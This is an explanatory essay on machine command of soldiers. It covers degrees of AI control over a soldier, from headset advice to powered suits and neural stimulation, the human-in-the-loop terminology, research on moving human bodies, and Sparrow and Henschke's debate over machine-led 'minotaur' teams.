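# Should an AI control soldiers? Machine command, incapacitated combatants and human control in war

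## What it means for a machine to control a soldier

Armies use software to find targets, plan routes and guide weapons, and they are testing headsets and powered suits for soldiers. Most law and policy on military autonomy deals with autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Much less of it deals with whether an AI may tell a soldier where to go and whom to shoot, or whether a machine may move a soldier's limbs.

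Suppose a blast knocks a soldier unconscious in a firefight. The soldier is wearing a powered suit, a frame with motors at the joints, and a network connects the suit to the rest of the unit. The motors still run, so software could walk the suit to safety with the soldier inside, lock the legs and hold the position, or keep firing the soldier's rifle.

The case is hypothetical, and real equipment does far less. *New Exoskeleton Designed to Facilitate the Self-Evacuation of Wounded Soldiers*, published by the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command in May 2026, describes a folding leg frame called IBEX. The seven-pound frame carries the body's weight past a broken shin, so that the casualty can walk away without the two to four bearers and security team that a litter requires. The wounded soldier still does the walking and chooses where to go, so on an unconscious soldier the frame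 works only as a splint.

### Five degrees of control

The weakest form of machine control is advice. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, describe a mixed-reality headset that the US Army was developing and the AI functions it wanted, including target detection and a "digital battlefield assistant". If such a headset marks a figure in a window as a threat, the soldier is free to look again and hold fire. Sparrow and Henschke doubt that this freedom would last. People over-trust machines that have usually been right, a tendency called automation bias, and a system that combines drones, satellites and helmet cameras will often have more information than the soldier. A soldier who overrules it therefore risks the squad's lives. Sparrow described the result as advice with "the moral force of orders" on the U.S. Army War College's *Conversations on Strategy Podcast* (2023).

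Orders from machines, as distinct from advice, are already common in civilian work. Sparrow and Henschke note that workers in Amazon's warehouses follow a handheld device's instructions on what to collect and from where. The software stores goods wherever that shortens the collecting time, so the workers could not find them unaided. A military counterpart would be a gun crew that tows, emplaces and loads a gun while a computer picks the target. The crew can still prevent the gun from firing by refusing to load it. But if officers stand behind the machine's instructions, a soldier who ignores one is disobeying, which makes refusal more serious than it is with advice. Like the warehouse workers, the crew may also know too little about the whole operation to judge when they ought to refuse. Advice and orders together make up machine direction, in which the AI decides what the soldier should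 do but the soldier still moves his or her own body.

A machine can also control soldiers by controlling the vehicle they are in. On a modern airliner, automation does most of the flying while the pilots stand by to intervene. A military pilot in that position can take over as long as the designers have kept manual controls. Crew members further from the cockpit have less control. Sparrow imagines a mechanic who greases the engines and reloads the torpedoes on a submarine whose onboard computer chooses what to attack and when. The mechanic can refuse to reload but still has to go wherever the submarine goes.

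In the fourth degree, the machine moves the soldier's body from outside, through a suit or through electrodes that make the muscles contract. Suits built so far mostly assist the wearer. TechRadar's *This soft robot exoskeleton helps soldiers carry more equipment* describes a soft suit from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that pulls on powered cables to add force to steps the soldier is already taking. The U.S. Army's *Special Operations Command leads development of 'Iron Man' suit* describes an older plan that came a little closer to the opening case. Its armour would have sensors for heart rate and body position, and might start giving oxygen or controlling bleeding if the wearer was wounded. It would then be acting for someone who could not act, but it would treat the wearer, not move them. If a suit did walk by itself, a conscious wearer could strain against the motors, perhaps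 in vain, or pull a release if there was one, but an unconscious wearer could do neither.

In the last degree of control, the machine acts through the nerves or the brain, for instance through an implanted brain-computer interface whose signals make a hand close on a trigger. A soldier can at least try to hold still against a suit, but these signals would enter the same pathway the soldier would use to hold still. The soldier could refuse only in advance, by declining the implant or insisting on a working off switch. Control from outside and control through the nerves or brain both count as bodily control.

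The degrees of control measure how much of the action the soldier has given up, not how dangerous the machine is. A suit that carries an unconscious soldier behind a wall takes far more control than a headset that mistakenly marks a farmer as a gunman, but the headset may well do more harm.

### Who decides, who moves and who can stop it

"Control" covers three questions: who decides what will happen, who carries out the movement, and who can stop it. Scharre (2016) makes nearly the same distinctions in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, where he lists the roles a human can play in an attack. The essential operator is needed for the weapon to work at all, the moral agent judges whether this use of force is right, and the fail-safe can halt the weapon when it malfunctions or when circumstances change.

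His example comes from the Kosovo air campaign. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. Their missile was the kind that a weapons officer steers by remote control, watching through a camera in its nose. One crew launched at the coordinates they had received, before they could see the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing anyone could identify as a radar.

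The crew filled all three roles at once, but Scharre points out that the roles can easily be separated. A satellite-guided bomb steers itself, so nobody in the aircraft is an essential operator after release, but the crew remain moral agent and fail-safe if they can still see the target and call the bomb off. On a hospital ward, a machine keeps the patient alive while people decide whether it should continue.

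Applied to soldiers, this distinction shows that people use "machine control" for two nearly opposite things. Under machine direction, the machine decides and the soldier moves. When the suit moves an unconscious soldier, either a person or the software may decide where to go. If a medic watching a video feed chooses the route and can stop the suit at any time, the machine has taken over the soldier's movement but no one's judgement. If the software picks the route and nobody is watching, the machine has all three roles. The soldier experiences nothing in either case.

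### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe human control by the human's place in a loop of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise it or intervene while it runs. Scharre's example is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out whether it worked only after returning.

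The American C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system), a gun that protects bases by shooting down incoming rounds, illustrates all of this. The US Navy's sea systems command, NAVSEA, lists it as an adaptation of Phalanx, a gun that defends ships. Radars detect and track a round, and the software marks a no-fire zone around any friendly aircraft. A human operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button. The system does the rest, including the aiming. A 2007 briefing by the manufacturer, Raytheon, offered the land-based Phalanx with both "man-in-the-loop" and autonomous operation. Scharre judges that the C-RAM could in theory complete lawful engagements on its own, but the Army chooses to keep a human in the loop.

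If the gun is set to fire unless someone stops it, the same operator is on the loop. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with comparable defensive systems that have such a mode. They have it because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve shots. However, the gun may fire at several wrong targets before the operator notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, and acts.

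So a weapon's place on this scale depends on rules as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a newer example, the Altius drone from the arms company Anduril. It can reportedly fly its whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack.

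Official American terms do not correspond exactly to the loop terms. The Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an "autonomous" weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so an autonomous weapon may or may not have someone watching it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that American policy contains no general rule that a human must be in the loop, although officials often cite one. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive.

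These terms have two gaps when applied to a soldier in a suit. The directive leaves out unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it probably would not apply to a suit that only carried its wearer to cover, while a suit that fired a rifle would be much harder to exclude. "Human in the loop" also does not specify which human. If an officer ten kilometres away approves every step the suit takes, the human in the loop is the officer rather than the soldier wearing the suit.

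### A central AI or software in each suit

The controlling software could be central or local. A central AI gathers information from many soldiers and sensors and decides for all of them. Local software travels with each soldier and uses only what that soldier's own equipment can detect. Sparrow and Henschke consider the extreme form of the central model, in which the AI equivalent of a general commands a force of humans and robots. They say this is not yet feasible, mainly because simulations still represent real weapons, units and terrain too poorly to train such a system. In practice, the two models are likely to be combined, with a central system choosing the destination and local software keeping the suit upright on the way.

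A central AI can see that a soldier is heading for a ditch already under fire from the next field, but it needs a radio link, which enemies can jam. Scharre describes three rules that designers could give an uncrewed vehicle for when it loses contact with its human controllers. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that humans have already approved, and does not use lethal force even to protect itself. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" vehicle may also attack targets that no human has approved.

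The choices for an unconscious soldier's suit look much like those for Scharre's vehicles: withdraw, hold and shoot back only if attacked, or keep fighting. Scharre allows that a limited right to self-defence might be warranted even though his vehicles are empty and self-defence would save only equipment. Because a suit has a person in it, letting it shoot back if attacked is even more tempting, and a mistake under any of the three rules would do more harm to the side that wrote them.

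Software that runs locally does not depend on a link, but many suits could still fail at once. If every suit runs the same program, they all share its flaws, and Scharre's worst case is a large number of identical weapons failing together. He also stresses the importance of physical access. Today's automated guns are on ships, vehicles and bases, where people nearby can disable them even if the software stops responding, but the person nearest the suit's off switch is the unconscious soldier, who cannot use it.

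### The legal duties in an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three basic duties on anyone who attacks. Anews, a Turkish news outlet covering the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, lists them as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm and taking feasible precautions to protect civilians. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include checking what the target is, choosing means that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target is not what the attacker thought. The weapons officer over Serbia called off an attack with three seconds to spare. These duties barely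 apply to a suit that walks its wearer to cover, because it attacks nobody. If the suit keeps shooting, they apply to every burst, and the soldier holding the rifle cannot perform any of them. The shooting also puts the soldier's own protection in question, because an incapacitated fighter is normally hors de combat, or out of the fight, and the enemy may not attack him or her.

### Three positions

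One position is that an AI should direct soldiers wherever it does so better than human commanders. A narrower position is that a machine may take control only when a soldier is incapacitated, and then only briefly and for a limited purpose. The opposing position is that humans should keep making the decisions about military force, however well machines come to perform.

Few writers hold any of these views without reservations. Sparrow and Henschke find the military case for "minotaur" teams, in which the machine leads and humans follow, "remarkably strong", but in the same article they worry about giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths. Scharre, on the podcast with Sparrow, asked whether humans should keep some tasks even when machines could do them.

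The positions also conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. The argument for AI direction is about who makes decisions, and it can succeed even if no machine ever moves a soldier's body, while emergency takeover is mainly about who controls the soldier's movements. Someone who rejects AI command could still accept a suit that carries an unconscious soldier to cover, especially if a medic chooses the route and can stop the suit. The same person would find it much harder to accept a suit that keeps firing, because the machine would then be choosing whom to shoot.

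## How far a machine can move a human body

No publicly known suit could walk an unconscious soldier to cover. Walking takes dozens of muscles, constant balance and a feel for the ground. Making the soldier's finger press a trigger would be much easier because only that finger has to bend, and laboratories already do something close to this with conscious volunteers.

A machine can act on the body through motors at the joints, electric current in the muscles, current near the organs of balance, or stimulation of the brain. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of 24 specialists at a five-day workshop. The workshop produced ten "grand challenges", meaning hard problems that often take about ten years to solve.

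### Powered suits

In a powered suit, sensors measure the angles of the joints and software calculates how hard each motor should turn. Motors can already move a limb against its owner's resistance. Working out where the legs should go next is harder than supplying the force, and suits that assist walking usually rely on the wearer to decide this.

*Whole-Body Motion Guided Reference Generation for Uncertainty-Aware Compliant Assistance* (2026) describes a recent controller of this kind. It turns random noise into a predicted path for the suit's joints, guided by the wearer's recent movement, the suit's sensor readings and a short description of the task. The description stays the same throughout, so the controller gets all its current information from the wearer's movement and the suit's sensors. If the wearer passed out, it would be predicting the next movement from a record of the wearer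 collapsing.

Other suits, called rehabilitation exoskeletons, move the legs of people whose legs are paralysed. Wearers usually need crutches, though a few models keep their own balance at low speed on flat floors. These suits are the closest to the one in the opening case, but their wearers are awake and hold up their own heads and trunks, shift their weight, look where they are going and ask to stop if something hurts.

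An unconscious wearer does none of this. The head, arms and trunk make up about two-thirds of the body's weight, and in a limp wearer they would hang from the straps and swing a moment after each step. The software would have to balance this shifting load. On rubble or a muddy slope, it would also have to find each foothold, which the wearer of an assistive suit does by looking.

The battery would also have to supply more power. An assistive suit provides part of the effort of walking, whereas this one would provide all of it and carry its own weight. Walking a hundred metres to cover might not take much energy, but the suit would need to have that energy left at the end of a long patrol. If the battery ran out halfway, rescuers under fire would have to remove the heavy frame or carry it along with the casualty.

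### Electrical muscle stimulation

Electrical muscle stimulation can move the body without an external frame. Electrodes on the skin send short pulses of current into the nerves beneath, and the muscle contracts whether or not the brain has sent a command, so in principle the method also works on an unconscious person. It comes from rehabilitation medicine, where therapists used it to restore movement after spinal cord injuries.

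The movements are fast but coarse. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the order in which the body recruits muscle fibres. The brain normally uses small, weak fibres that tire slowly and adds strong, fast ones only as it needs more force, which makes fine control possible. An external current activates both kinds at once, so the muscle responds sooner but jerkily. In one experiment the paper cites, the delay was about 10 milliseconds, compared with 23 for a voluntary contraction.

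The strong fibres also tire soonest, so a stimulated muscle weakens faster than one working normally. This hardly matters for a single finger tap, but a leg needs stimulation for as long as the soldier stands.

Until recently, a designer had to program every movement in advance. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an AI model generates the movements instead. The user wears a suit with electrodes and motion sensors, and glasses with a camera. In one example, she is in Germany and asks aloud for help with an unfamiliar window. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, works out from the camera image and her location that the window tilts. It then lists the movements needed, and current from the electrodes closes her fingers, turns the handle and bends her elbow to pull.

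On its own, the model chose the wrong wrist muscle and failed to recognise the type of window, mistakes that would matter more if the user were handling a rifle. To reduce such errors, Ho and colleagues added software that checks each instruction against the user's posture, the limits of the joints and what electrodes can do. The complete system made about a third as many errors as the model alone.

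The user is another check, because she confirms the plan before the current starts and can stop it by speaking or by resisting the movement. In the user study, the researchers deliberately gave some participants wrong movements, and the participants noticed, asked the system to try again and finished the task. That is a good result for tasks like opening a window, but it depended on conscious users, and an unconscious soldier would make the wrong movement because he could not notice or correct it.

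MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* uses Anthropic's Claude model to move a user's fingers and wrist on spoken request. Euronews (2026) reported demonstrations in which it made users wave, play piano notes and form an "OK" sign. In *Hand by Hand* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a language model that had learned from flight manuals guided people's forearms in a flight simulator, and they finished their tasks significantly faster.

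All these demonstrations involve hands and arms, not walking, and the equipment is still awkward. In the University of Chicago's *When AI Meets Muscle*, Pedro Lopes, who supervised the window project, compares the equipment to a "superhero suit" that researchers try out in the laboratory and says nobody could wear it in everyday life. The electrodes need calibrating for each person, and the current tingles.

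### Whether people feel that they moved

People cannot object to a machine moving them if they do not notice it. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) measured how much people notice. They wanted to use muscle stimulation to speed up reactions without destroying the sense of agency, the feeling of "I did this".

In the first study, twelve people tapped a touchscreen with the ring finger as soon as a target appeared. Unaided, they took 267 milliseconds on average. Each then did 50 more taps in which a pulse bent the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. After every tap, they rated their agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

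If the pulse came just as the target appeared, the finger moved far sooner than anyone could react, and the average rating was 1.25. If it came about 300 milliseconds later, the rating was 6.81, but the pulse no longer saved any time. Between these extremes, felt agency falls along an S-shaped curve as the time saved increases. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *g* for the milliseconds saved, the curve is:

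agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

On the fitted curve, agency drops to one half at a saving of about 78 milliseconds. The fit is only moderate (R² = 0.56), partly because some people made sharp yes-or-no judgements and others were often unsure. Kasahara and colleagues chose a saving of 80 milliseconds. They took 280 milliseconds as a typical reaction time and allowed 40 for the delay between the command and the tap, so they triggered the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target appeared.

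They then tested this timing on twelve new people. Participants who were trying to tap felt significantly more agency with the delayed pulse than with one that came as the target appeared, though less than when they tapped by themselves and felt only a tingle. When they relaxed and let the delayed pulse make the tap, their average agency rating was 1.1. The taps were not significantly slower when people relaxed than when they tried, which suggests that the current was moving the finger in both cases.

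So people may feel that they made a movement when a machine made it, provided they were about to make it anyway. One participant in the first study said of the taps he had rated 7, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS". If a soldier wearing such a device sincerely reported having fired, the report would be weak evidence that the soldier, rather than the device, had pulled the trigger. Tapping a screen is very different from shooting, though, and the researchers deliberately gave participants no decisions to make.

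Tanaka and colleagues added a decision by asking twelve people to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. With pulses at a fixed delay, as in the earlier study, they rarely managed to keep still, though one said, "I tried not to move." They were right in 50.4 percent of trials, about what they would have scored by tapping every time, and they rated their agency on red lights at 1.5.

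The device that Tanaka and colleagues built stimulates a muscle only when it detects the electrical activity that appears just before the wearer moves it. With the device, participants were right 89.2 percent of the time and rated their agency on red lights at 6.1. The trade-off was speed, as the device saved only about 23 milliseconds in a simple tapping test.

A device that moves only after the wearer begins a movement would not move an unconscious soldier. Emergency takeover would need a device that moves the body without that signal, the kind that conscious people could not resist. The same suit might use the safer method while its wearer is awake, but it would then need a reliable way to detect when to switch.

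### Steering through the sense of balance

Galvanic vestibular stimulation moves the body indirectly. A weak current between electrodes behind the ears changes the signals from the balance organs of the inner ear, so the person feels they are tipping over when they are not. Someone standing still leans towards the positive electrode to correct for this, and someone walking tends to veer to that side.

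This lets an operator bias a walker to the left or right, but not set the length of a step or choose where a foot lands. Walkers who can see where they are going correct much of the drift, and stronger currents cause dizziness and discomfort. Mueller and colleagues include the technique in their survey of bodily control, but it can only bias movements the body is already making. A limp body has no balance to correct, so the technique could not move an unconscious soldier.

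### Reading from the brain and writing to it

Brain-computer interfaces can read from the brain, write to it, or do both. A device reads by detecting brain activity through sensors on the scalp or implanted electrodes, and software translates that activity into commands. It writes by sending signals into the brain. These two abilities have nearly opposite effects on control, but discussions often conflate them. Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, gives the example of an artificial arm that both reads and writes. It moves when its owner thinks of moving it, and stimulates the brain so that the owner can feel how hard it is gripping.

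Reading from a soldier's brain lets the soldier control a machine such as a drone by thought. To move the soldier through the brain, a machine must be able to write to it. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes a University of Washington experiment that combined the two, reading from one person's brain and writing to another's.

Three pairs of volunteers took part, with the two members of each pair in buildings about a mile apart. The "sender" watched a computer game in which either an enemy rocket or a friendly supply plane crossed the screen. The sender could see when to fire but had no button. The "receiver" had a touchpad that fired the cannon but could not see the game, and sat facing a blank wall, listening to music or an audiobook through earphones.

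To fire, the sender imagined moving the right hand, which weakens a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. A cap of electrodes picked up the change, and a computer turned it into the movement of a cursor. When the cursor reached a target, a signal went over the internet to a magnetic coil against the receiver's head. A single pulse from the coil stimulated the part of the brain that controls a wrist muscle. The receiver's hand jerked upwards, fell back and pressed the touchpad. The transmission took about 650 milliseconds, more than twice as long as most people take to react to a light.

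The pairs destroyed 83.3, 25 and 37.5 percent of the rockets. They destroyed none in control runs, when the coil was turned so that its pulse could not move the hand. The most successful pair also shot down 37.5 percent of the friendly planes. Most errors came from reading the sender's intention, not from moving the receiver's hand. The receivers responded to almost every pulse, and a receiver pressed the touchpad without a pulse only once.

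Very little information passed between the brains. A block of 10 or 16 trials carried about 4 to 13 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For safety, the researchers left at least 20 seconds between pulses, which limited the link to 0.05 bits per second. The link could produce only that one jerk. Finding the right spot on the head and the right pulse strength took 10 to 30 minutes for each receiver, who then had to sit with their head held in place by a neck rest and padded prongs.

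Later experiments changed what the link carried more than how well it could move someone. In *Human-to-human closed-loop control* (Mashat, Li and Zhang, 2017), the sender's brain signal moved the receiver's hand, and the electrical activity in the receiver's arm then triggered stimulation that moved the sender's hand. Six pairs reached 85 percent accuracy when people controlled the loop.

Other studies did not try to produce movement. *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) used focused ultrasound on the brain area that registers touch in the hand. *BrainNet* (2019), which linked several senders to one receiver, stimulated the visual part of the receiver's brain. Tanaka and colleagues describe a newer technique in which magnetic pulses too weak to move anyone prepare the brain to react, but it shortens reaction time by only 8 milliseconds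 and needs large coils on the head.

Implants can do more. Electrodes placed over the spinal cord help some paralysed people to stand and walk, but these patients are awake, start the steps themselves and rely on walking aids for balance. Rao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a person's brain signals triggered ultrasound that moved the tail of an anaesthetised rat. Brain stimulation can evidently move an unconscious body, but moving a rat's tail is much simpler than making an unconscious person walk.

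### What armies have built

U.S. Special Operations Command planned a suit of "Iron Man" armour, called TALOS, to make soldiers stronger and better informed. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Creating Iron Man*, the command announced in February 2019 that the suit as first planned was not feasible. The programme could not combine armour, power, sensors and strength in one wearable machine, and an evacuation suit would need most of these too. But TALOS was planned for a conscious soldier, so its failure does not show that an evacuation suit is impossible.

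DARPA's non-surgical neurotechnology programme, N3, aimed to give able-bodied service members interfaces that could both read signals from the brain and send signals into it. Its director said the purpose was for soldiers to control drones and drone swarms "at the speed of thought". The signals sent into the brain could tell the operator what the drones had detected, which requires no control over the operator's muscles.

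Gielas goes further and writes that the United States and China are already field-testing brain-computer interfaces. Her article, on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, does not identify a particular test, unit or result. It does document investment. American defence agencies have asked for research proposals, and China has a national strategy that joins civilian and military work. In March 2025 China's healthcare security administration also added to its guidelines fees for implanting and removing the devices, a step in civilian medicine. The claim of field tests may be true, but having a soldier steer a drone by thought would not test whether a machine can control the soldier's movements.

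None of these accounts describes a system in service that moves a soldier's limbs without the soldier's will. Some fighter aircraft can pull out of a dive when the pilot blacks out, but they do so without moving the pilot's limbs. Secret programmes may exist, though they would face the same problems of balance, fatigue and precision as public ones.

### What an unconscious body lacks

A suit that could walk perfectly with a limp wearer might still injure or kill them. An awake person's muscles are always slightly tense. This muscle tone steadies the neck, keeps the trunk upright and takes some strain off the joints. Without it, the head drops and swings, and a shoulder strap that is comfortable on a conscious soldier may drag the arm partly out of its socket. The suit would have to support the head and trunk and spread the wearer's weight over padding, as a good stretcher does.

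The airway is a more urgent problem. When someone loses consciousness, the muscles that hold the tongue forward relax, and the tongue can block the throat. If the person is upright, the chin may also sink onto the chest and close the airway further. The cough and gag reflexes weaken or disappear, so blood or vomit can run into the lungs. A rigid collar might hold the head in a safer position, but it could not clear blood from the mouth. The suit would need to monitor the wearer's breathing and stop walking if that breathing failed.

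Holding an unconscious soldier upright is dangerous. A person who faints usually falls, and lying flat helps blood return to the brain. A suit that kept the soldier standing would prevent this, and the risk would be greater if the soldier had lost blood. Walking is therefore bad for the casualty's circulation, even if it is the only way out of the line of fire.

An unconscious soldier also cannot signal or avoid harm. If awake, the soldier would cry out when a motor bent a broken thigh, pull a hand away from hot metal and brace before a fall. The suit would have to detect fractures before moving a leg, limit the force at each joint and protect the face and hands. Its motors might also have to work against the wearer's muscles, because some people stiffen or convulse after a head injury.

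After reaching cover, the suit would still have to lower the soldier without dropping the head. If the injuries allowed, it would also have to turn the soldier onto one side so that the tongue didn't block the throat and fluid could drain from the mouth. It would need to release its straps quickly, since a medic cannot treat a chest wound through a locked frame.

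## The case for letting an AI direct soldiers

An AI that gives orders to a conscious soldier needs no motors or electrodes, because the soldier does the physical work. Sparrow and Henschke base their argument on this division of labour. They expect soldiers and machines to work in teams, many of them led by the machine. They call a machine-led team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body. In a centaur team, named after the creature with a human head and a horse's body, a person decides and the machines do the physical work.

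Sparrow and Henschke mostly predict that armies will fight as minotaurs. They also think there are good moral reasons to do so, though they find the prospect disturbing.

### Machines that decide better than they move

Early AI researchers thought chess and mathematics would be the hard problems because people find them hard. Computers turned out to be good at both, but robots still struggled to cross a cluttered room or pick up an unfamiliar object, tasks that had looked easy because children and animals do them without thinking. Sparrow and Henschke infer that in much of land and naval warfare, software will be able to do an officer's work before robots can do a private's.

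They think military writers overlooked this because the most successful military robots fly. A drone meets few obstacles and handles nothing. A soldier crossing a wood in winter has to judge which ice will hold, find a route that gives cover and guess where the enemy is. Clearing a building or setting up a gun is harder still for a robot. At sea, people have to load the weapons and service the engines, but software could plausibly choose a ship's route, run its air defences and rank its targets.

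Critics reply that software cannot judge whom the law allows it to attack. Sparrow and Henschke answer that this is often easy, because in some areas every enemy tank, submarine or fighter aircraft is a legitimate target, and existing AI can distinguish these from civilian objects. Their answer works better for vehicles than for people. It helps little when a squad relies on a headset to distinguish a gunman from a farmer, and infantry fighting is where robots are weakest and armies will need human soldiers the longest.

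Thomas Adams, whom Sparrow and Henschke cite, argued in 2001 that faster combat would leave people too little time to decide. An army that picks its targets sooner can strike while the enemy is still working out what has happened. If that army starts winning, its rivals have to copy it or risk defeat. Scharre described the same pressure in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

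The speed of machine direction helps most where soldiers can act in time but headquarters takes too long to tell them what to do, as when a gun battery is waiting for targets. If a squad needs two minutes to cross a field, getting the order a second sooner hardly matters. Against incoming missiles, a soldier has no time to hear an order and obey it, so speed is a reason to leave soldiers out altogether.

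A central AI might also direct more people at once. Scharre points out that armies divide themselves into squads, platoons and companies largely because no human commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. He is explaining what drone swarms could do, since software can coordinate every drone directly. Software could in principle also send separate orders to 10,000 soldiers, although each would still have to understand and carry out the order.

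### Friendly fire and the duty to protect soldiers

Sparrow and Henschke's moral argument starts from commanders' duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary risk, which few officers would deny. If soldiers directed by an AI could reach the same objective with fewer deaths, the extra deaths under a human commander would be unnecessary. The commander would then have a strong moral reason to hand the decisions to the AI. Sparrow and Henschke add that an AI could help prevent friendly fire, and that a country fighting for a just cause ought to field the most powerful force it can.

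This duty arises only if AI direction saves lives. Sparrow and Henschke explain how it might, but they give no figures. An AI that combines data from many sensors could find and rank targets quickly, which would give the enemy less time to shoot. If it also knew where every friendly unit was, it could withhold any target too close to one. However, it would lose track of a soldier whose radio had failed.

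Older automated weapons have a mixed record on friendly fire. Scharre mentions incidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air defence system, which has automated modes, attacked its own side. The Army keeps a person in the loop for the C-RAM gun because it worries about hitting friendly forces. Both systems are much simpler than the AI that Sparrow and Henschke have in mind. That AI might do better, but someone would have to demonstrate this before commanders had a duty to use it.

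Even an AI that lowered the average risk might raise the risk for some soldiers. In a podcast about their article, Sparrow and Henschke accept that such a system may sometimes have to send people into combat they are unlikely to survive. Human commanders do this too. A soldier chosen for such a mission might still ask whether the AI had weighed his life correctly, which a lower casualty rate across the army would not show.

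### Warehouses and trucks

The civilian examples are meant to show that people already work this way. Software directs the workers in Amazon's warehouses. In some warehouses, robots bring storage bins to a table, where a person lifts out the goods and packs them. Sparrow and Henschke say this reduces people to "the hands of machines".

Software directs warehouse work well partly because it controls the warehouse. It assigns each item a place and the items stay there, so its map is usually right. Enemy soldiers move, hide and use decoys to try to make the map wrong. An error in a warehouse may lead to a refund, but an error in war can kill the person who follows the instruction. A warehouse worker can also resign, whereas a soldier who walks away may face a court martial. Amazon's experience therefore shows that people can follow software's instructions all day, but it is poor evidence that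 software can plan against an opponent.

Long-haul trucking is closer to military work because the company doesn't control the road. Logistics software assigns the loads and routes, while the driver steers and deals with weather and traffic. Sensors report the truck's speed and position, and some systems automatically penalise the driver for infractions. An army could easily copy this. If a headset recorded every instruction a soldier ignored, officers could question the soldiers who ignored them, and soldiers would soon treat its instructions as orders.

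Sparrow and Henschke say that these arrangements have spread partly because they reduce road deaths. They cite no evidence for this, which matters because the claim is their nearest civilian parallel to the claim that AI direction would save soldiers. Even if the arrangements do reduce road deaths, an ambush is harder to avoid than an icy road because an enemy can predict a truck's route and move to intercept it.

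### Headsets and targeting software

Armies have taken some steps in this direction. The US Army's mixed-reality headset began as a version of Microsoft's HoloLens, and Anduril took over the programme in 2025. In a January 2022 request for information, the Army asked companies about target detection, "machine assisted mission planning" and "AI tactical predictions" for the headset. Target detection identifies what is in front of a soldier, while mission planning would suggest how he should respond and tactical predictions would forecast what the enemy is likely to do next. The request does not establish that the headset could do any of these things.

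Artillery is further along. Sparrow and Henschke cite a 2022 report in *The Times* about "Uber-style" technology that helped Ukrainian forces destroy a Russian battalion. Such software takes a target's position from a drone or a spotter and sends it to a gun within range, much as a taxi app sends a passenger's request to a nearby driver. The gunners still load and fire. If an officer chooses the target and the software only finds the gun, a human is leading the team. But if the software also ranks the targets and the officer usually accepts its ranking, the team is closer to a minotaur, even if the officer is formally in command.

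Sparrow and Henschke suspect that machines already lead their operators in the case of the C-RAM and Phalanx guns. They argue that a machine is in effect leading if its operator hardly ever contradicts it. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI presents a strike for human approval, algorithms may already have made many of the decisions that led to it. An officer with two targets on a screen can choose between them but may not know which others the software left out.

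### What worries Sparrow and Henschke

In the second half of their article, Sparrow and Henschke turn to the ethical problems, including the worry that an AI might not care about the people it commands. It might use soldiers as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more valuable robot. They distinguish the objection that the AI would waste lives from the objection that no machine should gamble with human lives at all. Evidence that the AI's units win battles and lose fewer soldiers should eventually settle the first objection, but it cannot settle the second.

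They give two philosophical versions of this second complaint. The first comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as tools, because they have free will and we owe it respect. It is hard to see how a machine could show that respect. The second comes from republican political thought, in which people are unfree if they live under someone's arbitrary power, even if they are treated kindly. Laws can avoid being arbitrary when people arrive at them by giving each other reasons. Software can produce a sentence that looks like a reason, but, as Sparrow put it in the podcast, it has no "skin in the game" and does not stand behind its words as a person does.

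Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both versions but doubt that they apply only to machines. Human officers also send people to die for larger purposes, and soldiers accept this when they enlist. That reply is weaker for conscripts and for soldiers who enlisted when all their commanders were human. Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with letting a machine send people to their deaths. Putting humans under the command of machines seems to express the idea that machines matter more, or are at least better.

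Sparrow and Henschke do not settle the conflict between the likely results of machine command, fewer deaths and more victories, and the conviction that some ways of treating people are wrong whatever the results. They say societies that refuse machine command will have to develop better robots, work out exactly why machine command is wrong, and consider an international ban.

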